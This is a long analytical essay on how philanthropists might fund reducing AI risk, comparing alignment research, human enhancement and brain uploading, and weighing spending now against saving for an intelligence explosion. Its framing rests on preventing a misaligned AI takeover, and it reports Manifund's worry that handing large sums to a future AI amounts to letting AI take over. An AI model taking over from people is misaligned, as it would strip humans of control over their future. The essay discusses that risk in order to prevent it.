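Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has come closest to backing all three routes. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a changing group of evaluators to recommend grants. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and a program combines his preferences with their estimates to propose grants. This is a practical way to apply the principle of moving money between applicants until an additional dollar would do equal good at each.

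In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, one group of evaluators recommended $46,000 for MIRI and another recommended $1,561,000 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Some of that gap may not reflect disagreement, since two of the six people in the first group, Soares and Malo Bourgon, work for MIRI. The same round recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a start-up trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. Such eggs would help infertile couples as well as embryo selection, and the announcement lists the grant's purpose only as general support.

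In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a separate round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". Its organisers warned that AI could replace the human species entirely, and argued that enhancing intelligence "creates an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". The round had a budget of $2 million to $4 million, with decisions due by the end of November. Climate change and animal welfare also had separate rounds, and the animal welfare round had the same budget. The fund put its main 2026 round, paid for by Tallinn and Moskovitz, at $63.6 million.

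tsvibt was one of the evaluators for the enhancement round. tsvibt's *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) told applicants what would appeal to this particular evaluator, who favours reprogenetics, meaning technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. It requires little understanding of the brain, and preventing disease would justify it anyway. tsvibt wanted something faster but saw no method that seemed likely to work, and was not very interested in projects that could at best raise intelligence slightly.

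The Foresight Institute is the most visible funder of uploading as a way to reduce AI risk. It offered $1 million to $1.2 million a year for neglected approaches to AI safety in three areas: neurotechnology and emulation, computer security, and the interaction of many AI systems. Foresight hoped that speeding up emulation might change the order in which technologies arrive, but it also invited applicants to investigate why funding emulation might be a bad idea. By 2026 the programme had grown to about $3 million a year, according to a listing by fundsforNGOs, but it had also taken on longevity and nanotechnology. Grants generally range from $10,000 to $100,000.

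Two smaller efforts have no comparable grant programme. AE Studio, a software company that also worked on brain–computer interfaces, uses money from its commercial work to pursue what it calls "neglected approaches" to alignment. It reasons that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible ideas, so trying several that are unlikely to work is more promising than adding another team to a popular one. Some of its ideas come from neuroscience, but this work counts as alignment research because it aims to align AI. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which tsvibt helped to found, promotes reprogenetics and brings together people who work on it.

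Individual donors face the same choice with less information. One LessWrong reader very much doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time and thought a dollar would do more good in a less obvious cause, but couldn't choose between enhancement and emulation. Emulation seemed to need far more money, but its progress might be easier to measure and regulators might interfere with it less.

Much more money is spent advancing these technologies for other reasons. Parents pay for embryo screening, and Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent disease. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $500 million a year over the past two decades, less than the figure djbinder used. Flourish, the company looking for the brain's "core algorithm", alone has about $500 million.

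| What the money is for | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, all listed funders | About $1.8 billion (expected) | 2026 | Sum of estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| AI safety, largest funder | Over $1 billion (expected) | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| One grant for alignment research | $160 million | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| MIRI, mainly to bring about a halt | $8 million (budget) | 2026 | MIRI |
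| Enhancement, partly to reduce AI risk | $2–4 million (planned) | 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Foresight's programme, with neurotechnology as one area | About $3 million | 2026 | fundsforNGOs |
| Basic neuroscience, for science and medicine | About $500 million a year | Past 20 years | *State of Brain Emulation 2025* |

The fairest comparison leaves out policy and security. The grant to Resolution alone is more than 20 times the size of the enhancement round and Foresight's whole programme combined.

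Medical funding pays for most of the science underlying enhancement, so counting only money given because of AI risk understates the field's resources. tsvibt advised applicants to find fields that are already progressing well and do the neglected work that would turn their results into strong enhancement. A few million dollars could matter a good deal if spent on that neglected work. Uploading has less to gain from medical research, because few doctors or patients need a complete brain emulation.

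### Why the other routes get so little

Expectations about timing explain part of the imbalance. A funder who thinks AI may transform the world within a few years will not expect much from children not yet born. But Coefficient Giving says it hedges across dates, and enhancement could matter most if AI takes decades. tsvibt doesn't think confident short forecasts make sense, with or without a pause. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money for 2026 would be $10 million, more than the enhancement round and Foresight's programme combined. Neither its 2025 article nor its 2026 account compares alignment with the other routes, so there is no public sign that it considered such a hedge and rejected it.

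The belief that uploading is harmful is another obstacle to funding it. tsvibt is "pretty skeptical" of brain emulation, partly because it is difficult "but mainly due to danger", and would need to change that opinion before wanting to help such a project. Even an evaluator chosen for the enhancement round would therefore turn most uploading projects away. This seems to be a real judgement about uploading, and the arguments about spillover give it some support.

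A shortage of good projects is another possibility. Even in AI safety, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that the funder receives no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to support. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes closing an open call for proposals so that staff could spend the time looking for founders. The shortage must be worse in emulation, because everyone in the world who focuses on it would fit in one workshop room.

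But projects are scarce partly because funding is scarce. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organisations that ought to exist, and it could do this for enhancement if it wanted to. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests uploading projects at several prices: technical roadmaps for $100,000, a university institute for $10 million, and an attempt to emulate an insect-sized brain for a few hundred million. Foresight's whole programme would take more than 30 years to pay for even a $100 million project.

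The enhancement round offers a modest test of whether the limit is money or a lack of good projects. Tallinn's fund has recently exceeded its own estimates when it liked the applications, recommending $34 million in 2025 after expecting at most $20 million. If the fund spends less than the enhancement round's budget, the likelier reason is a lack of good projects, but if it has to reject strong applications, the limit is money.

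Reputation and the law probably matter too, though it is hard to show how much. Embryo selection for intelligence reminds many people of eugenics, and funding it could damage the reputation of a foundation that also works on global health. Good Ventures does decline some grants that its advisers recommend, but the public example concerns conservative policy groups, and nobody has said that it also declines enhancement grants. tsvibt expects projects that ignore the public's ethical concerns to lose talent, money and the goodwill of regulators, and probably to fail. Editing embryos also faces legal barriers that alignment research doesn't. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

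Funding decisions are also less independent than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz's money reaches AI safety through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and his own gift to MIRI. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both funding Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same evaluation process as Tallinn's. If these two donors overlook something, much of the field will too, even if nobody copies anyone else.

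Matching arrangements then encourage other donors to fund the same work. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their income, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. A donor to an enhancement project that Good Ventures doesn't support gets no such match.

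## Whether to spend now or wait for more information

A funder who can't tell which route to fund can wait. A better-informed decision in three years might do more good than a guess now. But every route needs time to work, and nobody knows how soon an AI catastrophe could happen.

A funder who waits can save the money, pay for strategy research that compares the routes on paper, or pay for small trials of the routes themselves. Saving earns a return and keeps every option open, but the funder learns only what other people happen to discover. In a trial, a laboratory could test, for example, whether the structure of a neuron predicts how it behaves. The result would show whether Schons's plan for emulating a brain is realistic, and if it is, the experiment would also be an early step in carrying it out. Trials cost more than strategy research, but they keep trained people in the field.

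### What a study is worth

In an invented example, either alignment or enhancement is the right route, with equal probability. A budget does 10 units of good on the right route and 2 on the wrong one, so spending it now does 6 units on average. A study that picks the right route 80 per cent of the time raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If the delay reduces the good the money can do by a fraction *d*, waiting is better only when 8.4 × (1 − *d*) is more than 6, so *d* must be below about 29 per cent.

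| Chance that the study is right | Value of following it | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | None |
| 60% | 6.8 | 12% |
| 80% | 8.4 | 29% |
| 100% | 10 | 40% |

If the good a programme does is proportional to the time it has before AGI, a two-year study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth waiting for only if AGI is more than seven years away. If the study is right 60 per cent of the time, AGI would have to be at least 17 years away. Any real study of the choice between routes would probably be closer to 60 per cent than 80. Forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 expected even one of their best questions to narrow their disagreement by only about 5 per cent.

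A study is also worth less to someone who already has a firm view. Suppose the funder is initially 80 per cent sure that alignment is the right route. If the study favours alignment, the funder carries on as before. If it favours enhancement, the result offsets the funder's initial view and leaves the odds at 50–50, which is no reason to switch. Waiting for the study would waste time because neither result can improve the decision.

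These figures assume that the funder spends nothing while the study runs, but it could spend during that time too. Suppose ten years are left and the study takes two. The funder could split the money between both routes for the first two years, at a value of 6, and follow the study's findings for the other eight, at 8.4. The average is 7.92, compared with 6.72 for spending nothing until the study ends and 6 for choosing at once.

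Funding both routes while learning works well only if the funder can withdraw from the wrong one without having done harm. Wei Dai's objection to MIRI's mathematical research applies here. Doing research to gain strategic information can itself cause harm, because the work may bring AGI closer and be hard to stop. In the example, if the two years of trials did 2 units of harm that choosing at once would have avoided, the total would fall to 5.92, slightly less than the funder would have got by guessing. This is a good reason to start with trials whose results AI developers can't readily use.

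### When waiting rules out a route

When an option takes a long time to produce results, waiting for more information can rule it out. Suppose enhancement takes 25 years to produce researchers, and a moratorium will certainly end in 27 years. A funder who first spends three years on a study has only 24 years left, which is too short for enhancement. The money then has to go to alignment, which is worth 6 at best, whatever the study finds. The funder would do much better to start paying for enhancement now and decide after the study whether to continue. If starting early costs 1 unit, the funder ends up with 7.4.

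Few funders would know the deadline so precisely, and waiting loses less value when the deadline is uncertain. If a moratorium began today and had a constant 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a three-year wait would reduce the value of enhancement by about 14 per cent, because the programme would be less likely to finish before the collapse. A good study could easily make up for that loss. If the chance of collapse were 20 per cent each year, the wait would reduce the value by about 49 per cent.

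Delaying work on uploading does much less harm if djbinder is right that AI will soon make most earlier work on it obsolete. Alignment research loses some of its value each year it is delayed, but it won't be too late to start, at least until someone builds a superintelligence.

### Which kinds of work belong early

Toby Ord considered the timing of work on existential risk in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He gave one general reason to do work later, which he called nearsightedness, and four reasons to do some kinds of work sooner.

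Nearsightedness means that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find out that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Early alignment research was exposed to this risk because nobody knew what form AI would take. Enhancement is less exposed because a smarter person can work on whatever turns out to matter. Ord made the same point about other general-purpose resources, such as money and political influence. Uploading is highly exposed because better instruments or AI could make almost any method researchers develop now obsolete.

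Course setting means finding out whether a field is going in the wrong direction and, if it is, redirecting it. It does more good early, because less effort has been wasted. It matters most in alignment and related work, where there is currently the most effort to redirect.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Ord's example was a university degree, which is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. For alignment this might mean training researchers, and for uploading it might mean faster microscopes that every later project could use. Human enhancement is the most literal example, but it would take about 25 years for a selected embryo to grow up and start doing research, compared with a few years for a student to finish a degree and use it.

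Growth means using money or labour now to have more of it later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could lead to a hundred hours of work by other people, though he warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse. Growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. The enhancement and uploading fields are still small enough to have most of their easy growth ahead of them, but a larger uploading field would also produce more results for AI companies to use.

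The last factor is serial depth, the number of stages that must happen one after another. Ord was least certain about this factor because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Biology imposes much longer delays. More money can't make children grow up faster, and researchers will want to emulate a mouse before they try a person. Nobody knows how many steps in alignment depend on earlier ones.

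Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. But he was relying on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. On today's shorter forecasts, the time he reserved for research on specific risks has already come. He made an exception for some early research that would show whether a risk was credible or make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics, and this may now apply more to enhancement and uploading than to alignment.

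When the essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, readers discussed whether the movement had followed the right course. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power it needed, and had several times diverted people and money from the projects that made it grow.

### How fast to spend

In 2021 Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, built a mathematical model of when to spend money on AI safety. In the model, one decision-maker controls all the money for AI safety and chooses once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest for a return. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If enough research has been done by then, the AGI is friendly and any remaining money can do other good, but otherwise everyone dies.

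The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, so the model represents each with a log-normal distribution, in which the true value could be many times larger than the median. It finds the spending schedule with the best expected result over two centuries.

| Median date of AGI | Recommended spending, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
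| About 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

So the best spending rate in the model is higher when timelines are shorter, but even with the shortest timeline it is only 5 per cent a year. This is surprising, because in the model everyone dies if too little research is done. The rate is low mainly because Dickens gave money left over after AGI a value equal to the logarithm of the amount. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the best share to spend was much larger, in some conditions all of it.

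The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. This makes waiting look better than it is, because a real funder can't hire and train a thousand researchers in the year before AGI. The problem is worst for enhancement, where results come decades after the spending. Dickens called it a toy model and thought it more likely than not that people trying to improve the long-term future were spending too slowly at the time.

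A reader asked how the model applied to labour instead of money. Dickens tried a version in which researchers could recruit others, with a 20 per cent annual return. In that version, if the field had 1 per cent of the labour it needed and the median date for AGI was 2050, the best plan was for everyone to recruit until 2050 and only then begin substantial research. This takes Ord's advice to an extreme, and it fails badly if AGI arrives early. Dickens wasn't sure that the model represented labour correctly.

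### Saving for the intelligence explosion

How fast to spend became a more pressing question in 2026 because the AI boom was making many potential donors very rich. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity.

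In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that large donors should give most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. He thought it plausible that investments would grow 10 to 100 times as AI transformed the economy, because market prices did not yet reflect this. Money might also buy more by then, because a charity could put any number of capable AI workers on a problem at once, whereas having to find and train people now limits how fast it can grow. His examples included AI research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and on defences against biological weapons. In October, in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and Mia Taylor again discussed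 paying for AI labour during the explosion, and suggested that wealthy donors consider handing much of their giving over to others.

MacAskill himself considered several objections to waiting. New donors might crowd out money saved for later, and a donor's values might change during a long wait, which he suggested preventing by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. He also thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors, and worried that it might fail altogether if giving well on a large scale takes years of real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can replace.

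*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) is a reply on behalf of Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants. It reports that a draft of MacAskill's argument had a large donor giving perhaps 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought the share should be 30 to 50 per cent. For comparison, the fastest spending rate in Dickens's model would use up about 14 per cent in three years.

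Manifund argued mainly that other donors' wealth will grow just as fast. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly own AI shares already, and many have promised to give but can't yet sell. Suppose someone with $1 billion could supply half of all the relevant funding this year. If they wait until their money has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will have become $1 trillion. Their share will have fallen from a half to about 1 per cent. A higher return wouldn't raise their share, because it would multiply both sums equally.

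On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if a given share of the funding would do 50 times as much good later as now. MacAskill could reply that it might, since a trillion dollars' worth of AI labour could achieve far more than today's small field. But people would first need AI they can trust, which is the problem the money is supposed to solve. Manifund objected that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to a future AI and asking it to solve alignment sounded like letting AI take over.

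Manifund also argued that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that grants made now would show donors what works. MacAskill agreed that spending which makes later giving more effective would often be the best use of money today. He also wanted donors to fund the good opportunities that already exist, which he estimated at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They therefore disagree less about principle than the gap between 5 and 50 per cent suggests. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants to promising organisations already prepare for larger giving later, so it considers many more of them worth making now.

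Saving makes the most sense for uploading and the least for embryo selection, with alignment in between. djbinder estimated that $100 million spent before AGI would bring an upload forward by about nine days. If that money instead grew 10 to 100 times, to between $1 billion and $10 billion, it could buy between a tenth and all of the equipment needed to make an upload quickly once AI could do the research. Saving would also avoid speeding up AI through discoveries about the brain. With embryo selection, a richer donor in 2030 would still have to wait 20 years for the children to grow up. For alignment, saved money could pay for a great many AIs to do alignment research, but this would help only if enough work had been done beforehand to tell whether those AIs can be trusted.

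### What happens if humanity survives

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that the saved money would come too late to matter, because by then people would be dead or have lost control, or else things would be going well, with plenty of funding and the most important decisions already made. He did not object to hedging between different futures, but thought that investing in AI to give more later might also bring the danger sooner.

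Carol N suggested that the disagreement stems from MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. On this view, steering towards the best of them could do more good than making survival more likely. Someone who believes this has more reason to save, since it may become clearer during the intelligence explosion how to influence what follows.

The better choice can depend on how good the average surviving future is. Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Money spent now raises that chance by 1 percentage point. Money saved until later closes 1 per cent of the gap between the average surviving future and the best one. If the average surviving future is worth 90, spending now is worth 0.9 and saving is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so spending now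 is about 11 times better. If the average is only 20, spending now is worth 0.2 and saving is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so saving is about three times better.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a civilisation surviving but permanently falling far short of its potential, so MacAskill and Mowshowitz can both want to reduce existential risk while having different catastrophes in mind. Alignment research, human enhancement and uploading are all mainly meant to stop a misaligned AI from taking over. Mowshowitz has the better argument for that purpose, because money held back until after a takeover is useless.

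### Which dates to plan for

People who want to prevent a takeover still have to decide which forecast to plan for. A common answer is to act as if AGI will come very soon, since the danger is greatest then and fewer people will have prepared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions that advice. It compares how much good a person could do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

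Preventing a takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well, so its value is the reduction in the chance of a takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. Two researchers separately estimated the value of a future without a takeover as the chance that it would be close to the best possible one. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes as their values develop.

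| AI research fully automated by | First researcher's estimate | Second researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The researchers' estimates of the values differ about fourfold, but they agree that 2035 is best. They thought an early date would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power, and a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. On these estimates, someone planning for 2027 has to reduce the chance of a takeover by 29 to 54 per cent more than they could in 2035 to do as much good.

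Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that standard. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. With more time, they could build organisations and perhaps pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that people can control. Forethought therefore thought that work to prevent a takeover has most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away, with direct work mattering most if AGI arrives early in that range and funding mattering most if it arrives late. Work to improve a future in which humanity survives would have most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

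A funder still has to weight these figures by the probability of each date. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, planning for 2027 can be the better choice even if the funder can spend only half as much money well. The researchers also had little trust in their numbers, and said that if they had made the estimates on another day, the earliest date could easily have looked best.

Their estimates give no extra support to enhancement. It could help only if AI arrives late, and they valued preventing a takeover in 2045 about half to two-thirds as much as preventing one in 2035. But they didn't consider a world in which governments had agreed to halt AI for decades, which is what most supporters of enhancement hope for.

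### Acting before the forecasts agree

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued against waiting until it is clearer when AGI will arrive. He thought the uncertainty would probably last until AGI was upon us, when only crude responses would be possible. His 80 per cent range for the arrival of AI that transforms the world was three to 100 years. He wanted governments to do much more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspected that people already working on AI risk were neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results.

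Ord gave the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80 per cent of its value. Direct work on AI safety has a further advantage now because fewer people are doing it than will be later. Even so, he guessed that when someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

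The same calculation applies to enhancement. Ord didn't give a probability for 25 years, but a smooth curve through his median of 2038 and his upper limit of 100 years puts the chance that AI takes more than 25 years at about a third. Embryo selection would then keep about a third of its value even without a moratorium. Despite that heavy discount, a funder who thought it several times as promising as the alternatives could still choose it. Someone who shares the forecast that AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027 should discount it far more.

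### Questions to leave for later

AI may eventually make it much easier to choose between the routes. *Which questions can't we punt?* proposes that people who study AI strategy should postpone whatever they safely can. It guesses that AI will make the world's capacity for such research 100 times greater in about five years, though this could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Most strategic research done now would then be worth very little, unless it informs a decision someone has to make before then.

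On this view, researchers should put off much of the work on governing or aligning a superintelligence, and most questions about the welfare of digital minds. They should focus on the risks from AI systems that arrive before superintelligence, on making those systems safe enough to trust with harder problems, and on choices that would be difficult to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also argues that people can't leave every challenge to future AI, because some opportunities to act will close early.

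One reader thought the proposal relied too heavily on AI's help arriving in time. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will make today's work on a question redundant, the work loses only half its expected value. The best project on a question that could wait may easily be more than twice as good as the best one on a question that can't. Under a common assumption about diminishing returns, a 50 per cent chance of redundancy halves the amount of work worth doing on a question, and a 90 per cent chance cuts it to a tenth. A co-author of the proposal accepted the arithmetic but thought the chance of redundancy would often be above 90 per cent.

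Another reader pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, which AI can speed up, while other preparations have delays that AI can't remove. This distinction helps in choosing between the routes. People can wait to decide what rights an upload should have until someone is close to making one. But they can't rely on AI to decide which AI systems to trust, because they would first have to trust the system giving the answer. Campaigners for a moratorium can't wait for better advice either, because they need an agreement before AI is capable enough to give that advice.

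Whether to start an enhancement programme is harder to decide. A funder who left the decision to AI advisers in 2031 would get enhanced researchers in about 2057 instead of 2052. Under a moratorium that began now and had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the five-year delay would reduce the programme's value by about 23 per cent. In the example of the two routes, the delay is worthwhile if the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, but not if it is right only 60 per cent.
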